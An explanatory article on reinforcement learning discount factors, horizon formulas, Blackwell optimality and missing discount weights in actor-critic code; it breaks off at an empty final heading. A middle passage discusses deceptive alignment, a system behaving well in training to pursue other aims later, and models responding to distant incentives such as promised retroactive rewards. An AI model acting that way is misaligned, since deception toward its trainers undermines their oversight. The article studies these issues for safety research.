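# Discount factors, bandit formulations and horizon limits in reinforcement learning

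## Returns, value functions and horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a factory process or a conversation with a user, and after each action it receives a number, the reward.

The behavior that earns the most reward depends on how far ahead rewards are counted. A chess program that maximized the material won on its next move would lose most of its games, because the benefits of good moves often come much later. In other problems, later effects hardly matter, or the designers prefer that the program ignore them. The horizon is the number of steps ahead at which rewards still count. Designers can shorten it by giving later rewards less weight, treating each decision as if it had no effect on later ones,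 ending episodes early, or letting the agent plan only a few steps ahead.

### States, rewards and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. The probabilities of each reward and each next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that affects the future. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot's current camera image, which fails this requirement because it doesn't include the robot's velocity. Two identical images can go with different velocities, so the same action can lead to different places. A policy is the agent's rule for acting,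 which gives the probability of each available action in each state.

A step is one decision and need not take a fixed amount of clock time. A horizon of 100 steps may therefore last a fraction of a second for a motor controller and most of a year for a program that sets prices twice a week.

The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment. Some tasks break up naturally into episodes, such as single games or single trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state and the next one starts afresh, so the return can be a plain sum. Other tasks, such as running a chemical plant, go on without any natural end, and there a plain sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to weight the rewards by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

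Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The next reward has weight 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. If γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. If γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". The same formula covers episodic tasks if we treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

A "discount rate of zero" can mean opposite things. Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate", and some writing on AI safety describes agents with γ = 0, the most short-sighted setting, as having a discount rate of zero. Economists use the term for a different quantity, and for them a rate of zero means no discounting.

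### One now, or two later

A small example illustrates the effect of γ. The agent starts in state s₀ and has two actions. "Left" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Right" leads to s₁, from which the agent can only continue through s₂, s₃ and s₄. This path gives no reward until the fifth transition, out of s₄, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The agent therefore chooses between a reward of 1 on the first transition and a reward of 2 four steps later.

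| Action in s₀ | Return with γ = 0.5 | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 | 2 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 1.921 |

The fifth reward is multiplied by γ⁴, not γ⁵, because the first reward is not discounted. Left is worth eight times as much as right when γ = 0.5, but right is worth nearly twice as much as left when γ = 0.99. The environment and rewards are the same in both columns, so the change in γ alone reverses the best action.

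### Value functions and the Bellman equation

In most problems, the same action can lead to different returns because outcomes depend partly on chance. The value function averages over these returns. The value of a state under a policy, v(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows that policy from then on. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. An agent that knows the action values can choose well by comparing them.

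Values at neighbouring moments fit together. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The expectation runs over the policy's choice of action and over the environment's response to it. For the best possible policy the equation has the same form, except that the agent takes the action with the highest expected value:

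v\*(s) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γv\*(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

We can solve the example by working backwards from the far end. The value of s₄ is 2, since the next transition gives a reward of 2 and nothing follows. With γ = 0.5, the value of s₃ is half of that, or 1. The value of s₂ is then 0.5 and that of s₁ is 0.25, so the value of going right from s₀ is 0.125, as in the table. With γ = 0.99, the same steps give 2, 1.98, 1.960, 1.941 and 1.921. Each step uses a single transition, but the result at s₀ depends on a reward five transitions away, so a method that handles one step at a time is not necessarily a short-horizon method.

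An agent seldom knows the probabilities, so it has to estimate values from experience. A Monte Carlo return is a sum of the rewards the agent observed after a state, up to the end of the episode. A bootstrapped estimate combines one or more observed rewards with the agent's current estimate of the value of the state it has reached. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, explains that Monte Carlo returns give unbiased estimates of the true value, while bootstrapping lets the agent learn before the episode ends but relies on an estimate that may be wrong.

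### Why people shorten horizons

One mathematical reason to discount is that undiscounted sums cannot always rank policies. A policy that earns 1 on every step forever and a policy that earns 2 both have infinite sums. With γ below 1, the first has a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and the second has twice that. Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easier to solve. Starting from any guess at the values, each full pass of applying the equation's right-hand side multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The mathematical case for discounting is much weaker when every episode is sure to end. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats discounting as optional in finite tasks, where γ = 1 is a legitimate choice. In endless tasks, an alternative to discounting is to maximize the average reward per step.

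A more practical concern is that estimates of how to improve the policy grow noisier with the horizon. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the effect of one action gets mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. If each reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1, the plain sum of 1,000 rewards has a variance of 1,000. Discounting with γ = 0.99 brings that down to about 50, and γ = 0.5 to about 1.3. This reduces the noise by nearly removing late rewards from the sum, which also nearly removes any real effect the action had on them. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting as a soft limit on the horizon that biases the objective but that practitioners use anyway because it helps training converge. Schulman and colleagues consider bias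 more dangerous than variance, because more samples can compensate for high variance, whereas a biased method can settle on a poor policy however much data it has.

Short horizons also save data and computation. Planning further ahead generally takes more computing time, and it can make the result worse when the agent has had little experience, because the agent's model of the environment is then partly wrong and the errors compound with each step. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this on randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. They scored every policy with γ = 0.99 but let the planner use a smaller value. With little data, a smaller value often gave a better policy even by the long-horizon score, and the best value rose as the data increased. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor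 as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect in methods that learn by bootstrapping. For several of them, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the training loss, much as statisticians do to prevent overfitting. At γ = 0 the agent needs to know only the immediate reward for each action, not which state follows.

In AI safety the motive is different. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* starts from a worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other aim later. Such deception can be viewed as giving up reward now in exchange for reward later, so an agent that never makes such exchanges would seem to have no motive to deceive. In the post's example, pressing a button earns the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts both episodes leaves the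 button alone, because pressing it totals −9 and not pressing it totals 0. If the agent counts only the current episode, it presses the button for the +1.

The goal in the post is an agent that presses reliably, even though it ends up with less reward. Refraining from pressing stands in for deception, since it gives up something now for a later gain. More broadly, an agent should gain nothing from the delayed effects of its actions, whether those effects come through its own later rewards, the people who supervise it or its future training.

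Lowering γ as a safety measure sets a higher standard than the other motives do. An engineer who lowers γ to reduce noise usually still wants good long-term results, and benefits if the learned policy takes some long-term effects into account anyway. For someone who lowers γ for safety, the same outcome is a failure. A value of γ that is adequate for stabilizing training may therefore provide little guarantee that the policy will ignore long-term effects.

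### Objective, estimator and behaviour

The statement that an agent has a short horizon can refer to the objective, to the estimator used in training, or to the behaviour of the trained policy. The objective is the quantity used to rank policies. The estimator is the calculation that turns experience into updates. The behaviour is what the policy does after training, including in situations that did not occur in training. Anyone who sets a horizon, or judges a claim that one has been set, needs to know how far the objective and the estimator determine the behaviour.

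The symbol γ has different roles in different work. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* counts the discount factor as part of the objective. Schulman and colleagues take the undiscounted sum of rewards as their objective and use γ only as a parameter of the estimator, where it lowers variance but adds some bias. Jiang and colleagues use two discount factors, one fixed by the problem and one that the planner is free to choose. In code, the discount factor may appear only in a line that sets gamma to 0.99, and that line alone does not show which of these uses the programmer intended.

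In the example, suppose a team cares about the plain sum of rewards, so that right (2) is better than left (1), but sets γ = 0.5 in the estimator to reduce noise. The estimates are then 1 for left and 0.125 for right, so training pushes the policy left, following the estimator's short horizon rather than the objective's long one. If the team instead uses γ = 0.99 and an estimator that uses just one observed reward before bootstrapping, the horizon is still long once the value estimates are accurate. The estimate for going right is then 0.99 × 1.941, or about 1.921, and the policy goes right.

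An agent's behaviour is harder to infer from its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run right, not to seek the coin. Both habits earned full reward in training, so the rewards could not distinguish them. The case concerns what an agent pursues, but rewards can also fail to determine how far ahead it looks. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, an essay published in February 2026 by the AI-safety organization Redwood Research, argues that a model that acts to obtain reward could respond to remote incentives even if immediate rewards shaped it. For example, it might respond to an outside party's promise to reward it retroactively for its help. This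 is an argument, not an experimental result, but it describes one way a model's behaviour could extend beyond the horizon of its training objective.

*Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction using the terms myopic training, in which the rewards cover only the near future, and myopic cognition, in which the system's own reasoning considers only the near future. According to the post, myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. In the small example, a policy trained with γ = 0.5 goes left in s₀. It may give little weight to later rewards, or it may simply have learned to go left, and its choices look the same either way as long as the quick reward is on the left.

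## Choosing a discount factor for a given horizon

In the small example, the best action is left when γ = 0.5 and right when γ = 0.99. A designer who wants a particular horizon needs to know at which γ the best action changes, and which γ gives a horizon of ten or a hundred steps. The γ for a given horizon depends on how we define the horizon, because the weight γᵏ of a reward k steps away shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero unless γ = 0.

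### Horizon formulas

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the discount weights. If S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, then γS is the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100, the same total as 100 undiscounted steps. The weights after the first H steps add up to γᴴ/(1−γ), a fraction γᴴ of the total. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, more than a third of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon when γ = 0.99.

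The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. Setting γʰ = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives h = ln 2/(−ln γ). Half of the total weight lies within the half-life. The ε-horizon, the number of steps that holds all but a small fraction ε of the total weight, is usually much longer. Setting γᴴ = ε gives H = ln ε/ln γ, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) rounds up to a whole number of steps.

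| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life, ln 2/(−ln γ) | ε-horizon for ε = 0.01, ln ε/ln γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 43.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 458.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 4,602.9 |

Authors use different names for these horizons. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon", while Leike's effective horizon depends on ε. For γ = 0.99, "effective horizon" could mean 69 steps (the half-life), 100 steps (1/(1−γ)) or 459 steps (Leike's definition with ε = 0.01).

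Solving each formula for γ gives γ = 1 − 1/H for the effective horizon, γ = 2^(−1/H) for the half-life and γ = ε^(1/H) for the ε-horizon. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.99, 0.993 and 0.955. Either of the higher values is suitable if the agent should take account of rewards 100 steps away. A γ of 0.955 makes those rewards count for almost nothing, but it also cuts the weight of a reward 50 steps away to 0.1. Geometric weights shrink by the same factor at every step, so a γ low enough to suppress rewards beyond the horizon also suppresses many of the rewards within it.

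Leike proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring all rewards past the ε-horizon changes the value by at most ε, measured as a fraction of the largest possible return. Even an ε of 1% can matter. When γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, so the ignored rewards can be worth as much as one full reward received immediately.

The same increase in γ lengthens the effective horizon much more when γ is close to 1. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5 steps, while the much smaller increase from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) therefore spaces the discount factors in its grid-world comparisons so that each has roughly twice the effective horizon of the one before, from 2 steps to 512.

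### A chance of ending at each step

γ can also be read as the probability that an episode continues after each step. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but its episode ends with probability 1−γ after every step. It survives k steps with probability γᵏ, so a reward r at that point adds γᵏr to its expected total, exactly as under discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states this as an equality of value functions that holds for every policy, so the discounting and non-discounting agents rank all policies in the same way.

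If γ is the probability that an episode continues after each step, the effective horizon is the average length of an episode, and the half-life is roughly the median. With γ = 0.99, an episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step and lasts 100 steps on average, but about 37% of episodes last longer than that and about 1% last longer than 458 steps.

When the real process can end early, γ can be set to the probability that it continues after each step. If one user in twenty leaves a conversation after each message, whatever the program has written, then γ = 0.95 represents that risk. This works only if the chance of ending is the same in every state and after every action. If some actions make users leave sooner, a constant γ doesn't capture that effect, which the designer may care about. It is also easy to count the risk twice. If the training environment already ends episodes with a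 1% chance per step and the designer also sets γ = 0.99, the combined weight is 0.99² ≈ 0.98 per step, and the effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

The discount factor applies per step, so changing the length of a step changes the horizon in clock time. With γ = 0.99, the program that sets prices twice a week has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 50 weeks. If its owners switch to daily prices and leave γ unchanged, the horizon falls to 100 days, or about 14 weeks. To keep the 50-week horizon, they should raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. A day is 2/7 of half a week, so the new γ is 0.99^(2/7), or about 0.9971. In continuous time, Fedus and colleagues write γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the rate at which the process ends, and for a step of length Δ this becomes e^(−λΔ).

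### When a later reward wins

Suppose the agent can have a reward r now or a larger reward R after a delay of k steps, with nothing else at stake. It should wait if γᵏR > r, or equivalently if

γ > (r/R)^(1/k).

In the running example r = 1, R = 2 and k = 4, so the threshold is (1/2)^(1/4), or about 0.841. The best action is left below this threshold and right above it. Since R is twice r, right is best when the discount factor's half-life is longer than four steps.

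The effective horizon is a poor guide here. With γ = 0.8 it is five steps, just long enough to include the fifth transition, where the reward of 2 arrives. But that reward is worth only 2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82 after discounting, so left is still better. γ = 0.85 and γ = 0.999 give the same policy, although their effective horizons are about 7 and 1,000 steps. Changing γ changes the best action only if γ crosses a threshold set by the rewards.

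Samiei and colleagues give a similar problem, with an immediate reward of 10 on the left and a reward of 200 on the right four steps later. They put the switch at γ = 0.5, but they calculated the values only at intervals of 0.1. The rule puts the switch at γ = (10/200)^(1/4), or about 0.473, and at 0.5 the right branch is already worth 12.5, compared with 10 for the left.

An agent that plans approximately may not switch from one strategy to another at a single value of γ. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated an agent that knew its environment and chose actions by randomly sampling possible futures. It could collect a reward of 4 on each step or follow a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the immediate reward and collected a total of 792 over 200 steps. At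 0.6 or above, it always followed the path and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, and they suggest this was probably because the values were so close that sampling errors determined the choice.

By the same rule, a large enough reward at any delay can outweigh an immediate one whenever γ is above zero, so a small γ is not a cutoff. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 1/1,024, so it outweighs an immediate reward if it is more than 1,024 times as large. This matters for safety in the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*. If we treat each episode as one step, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10γ, so the agent presses only if γ is below 0.1. If the later penalty were 1,000 instead of 10, γ would have to be below 0.001 for the agent to press.

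A designer can get a firmer limit by bounding the rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum M, the rewards after the first H steps together contribute at most γᴴM/(1−γ). With γ = 0.5, M = 1 and H = 10, this is about 0.002. Later rewards then cannot reverse a choice if the discounted rewards of the first ten steps differ by more than 0.002. They can still determine closer choices, and if two actions are tied over the first ten steps, any later difference, however small, breaks the tie unless γ = 0.

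### Preferences that switch more than once

Raising γ can move an agent from delayed rewards back to an immediate one, as in the "hazard fork" of Samiei and colleagues. Going left earns 10 at once. Going right earns 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². Going right is therefore better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

| γ | Left | Right | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Left |
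| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

The two returns are equal when γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724. When γ is low, the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily to exceed 10. At intermediate values, the gain still counts substantially, and the later loss counts much less. When γ is high, the loss nearly cancels the gain.

Shortening the horizon can therefore make an agent accept a harm that it would avoid with either a longer or an even shorter horizon. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 as a precaution would make the agent incur the loss of 50 that it previously avoided. Testing only the ends of a range can miss this, since the agent takes the same action at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8.

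With finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy switches only finitely many times as γ varies. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give the standard proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, so the policy's value in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it equals zero at only finitely many points unless it is zero everywhere. The range from 0 to 1 therefore divides into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). The hazard fork has three segments and the running example has two.

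### Blackwell optimality

A policy that is optimal on the last segment, for every γ sufficiently close to 1, is called Blackwell-optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Going right is Blackwell-optimal in the running example, and going left is Blackwell-optimal in the hazard fork.

Blackwell optimality is stricter than maximizing the long-run average reward per step. Rewards in any finite stretch of time do not affect that average, so a policy that wastes its first thousand steps can have the same average as one that wastes none. A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximizes the average, but it cannot waste those steps if a better start is available.

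Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. The lowest such value is about 0.841 in the running example and 0.724 in the hazard fork. A designer who wants long-term behaviour could set γ just above the lowest such value for the problem, and raising it further would bring no benefit. But we found these values by solving the problems, which is what the agent is supposed to do.

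Denis (2019), in the work-in-progress paper *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, quantifies this difficulty for a simple kind of environment. An agent can stay where it is and earn a small reward ε on every step, or travel for H steps without reward to a place where it earns 1 on every step. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and travelling is worth γᴴ/(1−γ), so staying is better whenever ε > γᴴ. This is the reversal rule again, and travelling is better only when γ is above the critical value ε^(1/H). With ε = 0.01, the critical value is 0.631 for a distance of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 and 0.995 for 1,000.

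A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate the critical value of γ from the formula. Denis shows that knowing only two of these is not enough, because for any γ the designer picks, some environment consistent with the known facts makes it too low. For example, if the distance is unknown, the large reward could be too far away for the chosen γ. Denis calls every γ below the critical value "myopic", a much broader use of the word than the usual γ = 0. By this definition, nobody can tell whether γ = 0.99 is myopic without knowing the environment.

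His experiments also show that a γ just above the critical value, about 0.847 here, may not work in practice. He used a learning algorithm that guarantees a result within a chosen error tolerance. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the critical value and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs learned the policy that collects the small reward. With γ = 0.85 and a looser tolerance of 0.1, all five learned the policy that collects the large one. Close to the critical value, the two policies have almost equal discounted values, so an algorithm can meet its guarantee and still choose the one with the far lower long-run reward.

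With a full description of the environment, one can calculate a safe upper bound on the critical value, but the bound may be too close to 1 to use. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far for problems with integer rewards and rational probabilities. It also cites earlier results in which the effective horizon at the critical value grows like 2^(n/3) with the number of states n. At that rate, 60 states give a horizon on the order of a million steps, and the time needed to solve a discounted problem grows with the effective horizon. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), if γ is extremely close to 1, limited numerical precision can also make the computation select for the long-run average and miss finer distinctions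 between policies, so the best γ lies above the critical value but not too close to 1.

### Hyperbolic discounting and plans that change

Discount weights need not be geometric. Psychologists find that people and many animals discount hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + κt) for a delay of t, where κ is a positive constant. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $1 million today and $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but many of the same people would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366.

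With κ = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth about $0.92 million now, less than the million available today. If both offers are delayed by a year, they are worth about $14,800 and $13,500 respectively, so the person prefers the later one. But after 365 days that person faces the original choice and takes the million instead of waiting as planned. This reversal can't happen under geometric discounting, because the later offer is worth 1.1γ times the earlier one however far away the pair is.

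Hyperbolic and geometric discounting are both "sliding", meaning that the weight of a reward depends only on how far it lies from the present. Hutter notes that sliding weights lead to inconsistent plans unless they are geometric. An agent compares rewards t and t + 1 steps away by the ratio of their weights. One step later, the same rewards are t − 1 and t steps away, so the agent uses the ratio for those delays. Its preferences are guaranteed to stay the same only if the ratio is the same at every delay, which is true only of geometric discounting. An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead with equal weights also violates this condition, because the weight drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of its plan.

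In the simulation by Lamont and colleagues, the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one. It therefore never set out, and they described it as "eternally procrastinating". This happened at only one of the eleven values of κ they tried, so non-geometric weights make inconsistency possible but not common. When it does occur, the agent's current plan is a poor prediction of what it will do.

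Hyperbolic weights can be sensible when the agent doesn't know how likely the process is to end. Suppose again that the process may end at any step, but that the rate λ is unknown. If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, which favours low rates, its expected chance of surviving for a time t is exactly 1/(1 + κt). The discount rate falls over time because a process that has survived for a long time probably has a low λ. An agent that lowered κ as it survived would keep to its plans. The inconsistency arises when the agent restarts the original curve at every step.

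In a test by Fedus and colleagues, an agent had to choose among paths whose risk varied from one episode to the next. Hyperbolic discounting estimated the paths' true values with a mean squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.566 for the single discount factors they tried. One of those, γ = 0.975, still led to the right path despite its inaccurate values. Hyperbolic weights are a bad choice for limiting a horizon because they fall quickly at first but then so slowly that their sum is infinite, leaving no finite effective horizon.

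Non-geometric weights can also be consistent if they are tied to fixed dates rather than to the delay from the present. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives the example of a fixed lifetime, in which rewards count fully up to a certain date and not at all afterwards. Hutter analyses another schedule, which gives the reward on step n a weight of 1/(n(n+1)). At step n, half of the remaining weight lies within the next n steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. However, *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) shows that an agent can abandon its earlier plans if it applies a new γ to its whole future at each step, even though each γ alone would be consistent.

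An agent's horizon can grow over time even if its actions are consistent. Lamont and colleagues ran their agent with date-based weights similar to Hutter's and found no inconsistent actions. For about 100 steps, the agent took only the quick reward. It then began making trips to the large one, occasionally at first and eventually all the time, although neither the environment nor the weights had changed. In a test that covered only the first 100 steps, the agent would have looked short-sighted.

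## Checking that the algorithm optimizes the discounted objective

Thresholds such as γ ≈ 0.841 in the running example assume that the algorithm maximizes the discounted return. Setting γ in the code does not guarantee this. When a designer compares policies by their average value over the states they visit, γ does not affect which policy ranks highest. Most policy-gradient programs also omit γ from one of the two places where it belongs, so their updates do not follow the gradient of the discounted objective.

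### Why γ can drop out of the ranking

A policy in a continuing task can be scored by its average discounted value over the states it visits. This seems reasonable because the task has no natural end and the agent may never return to the state it started in. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) shows that this score ranks policies by their average reward per step, whatever the value of γ.

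For a given policy, let d(s) be the fraction of steps it spends in state s over the long run, r(s) its expected next reward there, and P(s, s′) the probability that it moves from s to s′. Its average reward is r̄ = Σₛ d(s)r(s), and its Bellman equation is

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′)v(s′).

Multiply both sides by d(s) and add over all states. The left side becomes the score J = Σₛ d(s)v(s), so

J = r̄ + γ Σₛ′ [Σₛ d(s)P(s, s′)] v(s′).

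The sum in brackets is the fraction of steps on which the agent arrives in s′. In the long run this equals the fraction of steps it spends in s′, which is d(s′). The last term is therefore γJ, which gives

J = r̄ + γJ, or J = r̄/(1−γ).

Since 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest J is the one with the highest average reward.

The identity requires a stationary distribution, d, of state frequencies that stay the same from one step to the next. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives the same derivation and assumes that the long-run frequencies do not depend on the starting state. The task must also be continuing. In an episodic task, the process eventually stays in the terminal state, where all rewards are zero, so every policy would score zero. Each policy's values must also be weighted by its own state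 frequencies. With one fixed set of weights for all policies, the sum in brackets no longer simplifies and γ matters again.

### A continuing version of the example

Suppose the running example never ends. Going right takes the agent through s₁ to s₄ and back to s₀, with the reward of 2 on the fifth step. Going left gives the reward of 1 at once, then takes the agent back to s₀ on a separate path over four steps without reward. Both loops take five steps, so going right averages a reward of 2/5 = 0.4 per step and going left averages 0.2. With γ = 0.5, the values along each loop are as follows.

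| Steps since leaving s₀ | Value, always left | Value, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (in s₀) | 1.032 | 0.129 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.258 | 1.032 |
| 4 | 0.516 | 2.065 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The averages equal r̄/(1−γ), as the identity requires. Right's average is twice left's for every γ below 1.

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest discounted value in its current state. It has a choice only in s₀, and both loops take equally long to return there, so it goes left when γ is below about 0.841, the same threshold as in the episodic version. Naik and colleagues make the same point with a very similar problem.

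With γ = 0.5, a plan to go left from s₀ is better from every state. In s₄, for example, it is worth 2.516, compared with 2.065 for a plan to go right. But an agent that always goes left is never in s₄, so its average doesn't include the value of that state. An agent that always goes right spends a fifth of its time there, one step from the reward of 2. Comparing whole policies credits the policy of going right for the time it spends in valuable states. A greedy update takes the current state as given and counts later states only through their discounted rewards.

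The difference is clearest when γ = 0. The value of a state is then the expected next reward, and the identity reduces to J = r̄. Going left gives next rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 around the loop, and going right gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. A greedy agent with γ = 0 goes left. But a designer who runs both policies and keeps the one with the higher average immediate reward will choose right, even though no state's value includes a later reward. Selecting learners by the reward they collect can likewise favour long-term behaviour, even if each learner is myopic.

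### The weight that actor-critic code omits

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that increases an objective. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, that direction is

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. ∇log π is the direction that makes an action more likely, and the action value q scales the update in that direction. Inside q, γ discounts later rewards only back to step t. The weight γᵗ discounts the whole contribution of step t back to the start. With γ = 0.99, this weight falls to about 0.007 by step 500.

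Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a value estimate, the critic. They usually discount in the critic but leave out the weight γᵗ in the actor's update. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, in practice, programs store the steps of many episodes in a buffer and draw training batches from it uniformly, so a step late in an episode counts as much as an early one. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight omitted the weight, and only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out.

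The omission does no harm in the running example, because the agent has a choice only in s₀ and every visit to s₀ pushes the policy in the same direction. The omission matters when the same parameters control behaviour in many states, as in a neural network, because a change that improves late steps can make early steps worse.

*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) demonstrated this with a one-parameter policy. The state starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per step until it reaches 1, whatever the agent does. The reward is −(a − s)², so the best action always equals the state, but the policy must use the same average action, θ, in every state. With γ = 1, the best θ is about 0.5. A lower γ makes the early states count more, so the best θ falls to about 0.45 for γ = 0.995 and 0.01 for γ = 0.5. Algorithms with the weight found these lower values, while those without it stayed near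 0.5 for every γ.

Thomas suggested that the unweighted algorithms are closer to maximizing average reward. He proved that one family of them follows an average-reward gradient under certain conditions, such as when the policy does not affect how often each state occurs. But under that condition a policy's average reward depends only on its immediate rewards, so the result doesn't show that these methods optimize long-term reward when actions affect later states.

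Nota and Thomas proved that the unweighted update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it makes the right choice in two successive states, which it does with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The undiscounted objective is p₁p₂ and the discounted one is γp₁p₂. The discounted gradient has a factor of γ in the components for both choices, and the undiscounted gradient has it in neither. The unweighted update has it only in the component for the first choice. The mixed second derivatives of a smooth objective must be equal, and the unweighted update violates this condition for every γ below 1.

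Another of their examples uses γ = 0 and a policy whose probabilities of choosing actions a₁ and a₂ cannot vary between states.

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always a₂ | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

The action in the second state determines the third reward, but with γ = 0 the update ignores that effect. The first state pushes the policy towards a₁, and the second pushes it twice as hard towards a₂. Without the weight, the policy converges to always choosing a₂, which gives the lowest possible first reward and the lowest possible total. With the weight, only the first state affects the update, and the policy learns to choose a₁. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher if the problem is long enough.

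The case γ = 0 also shows that a designer may not always want to add the weight. The weight is 1 on the first step and 0 on every later one, so the actor learns nothing from the rest of the episode. A designer who wants every decision to be myopic can leave out the weight so that the actor trains on every step. In the table, a₂ has the higher immediate reward in the second state, so it is the myopic choice there. The designer has to decide whether the objective is the discounted return from the start of the episode or myopic choices throughout.

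### How much the omission matters in practice

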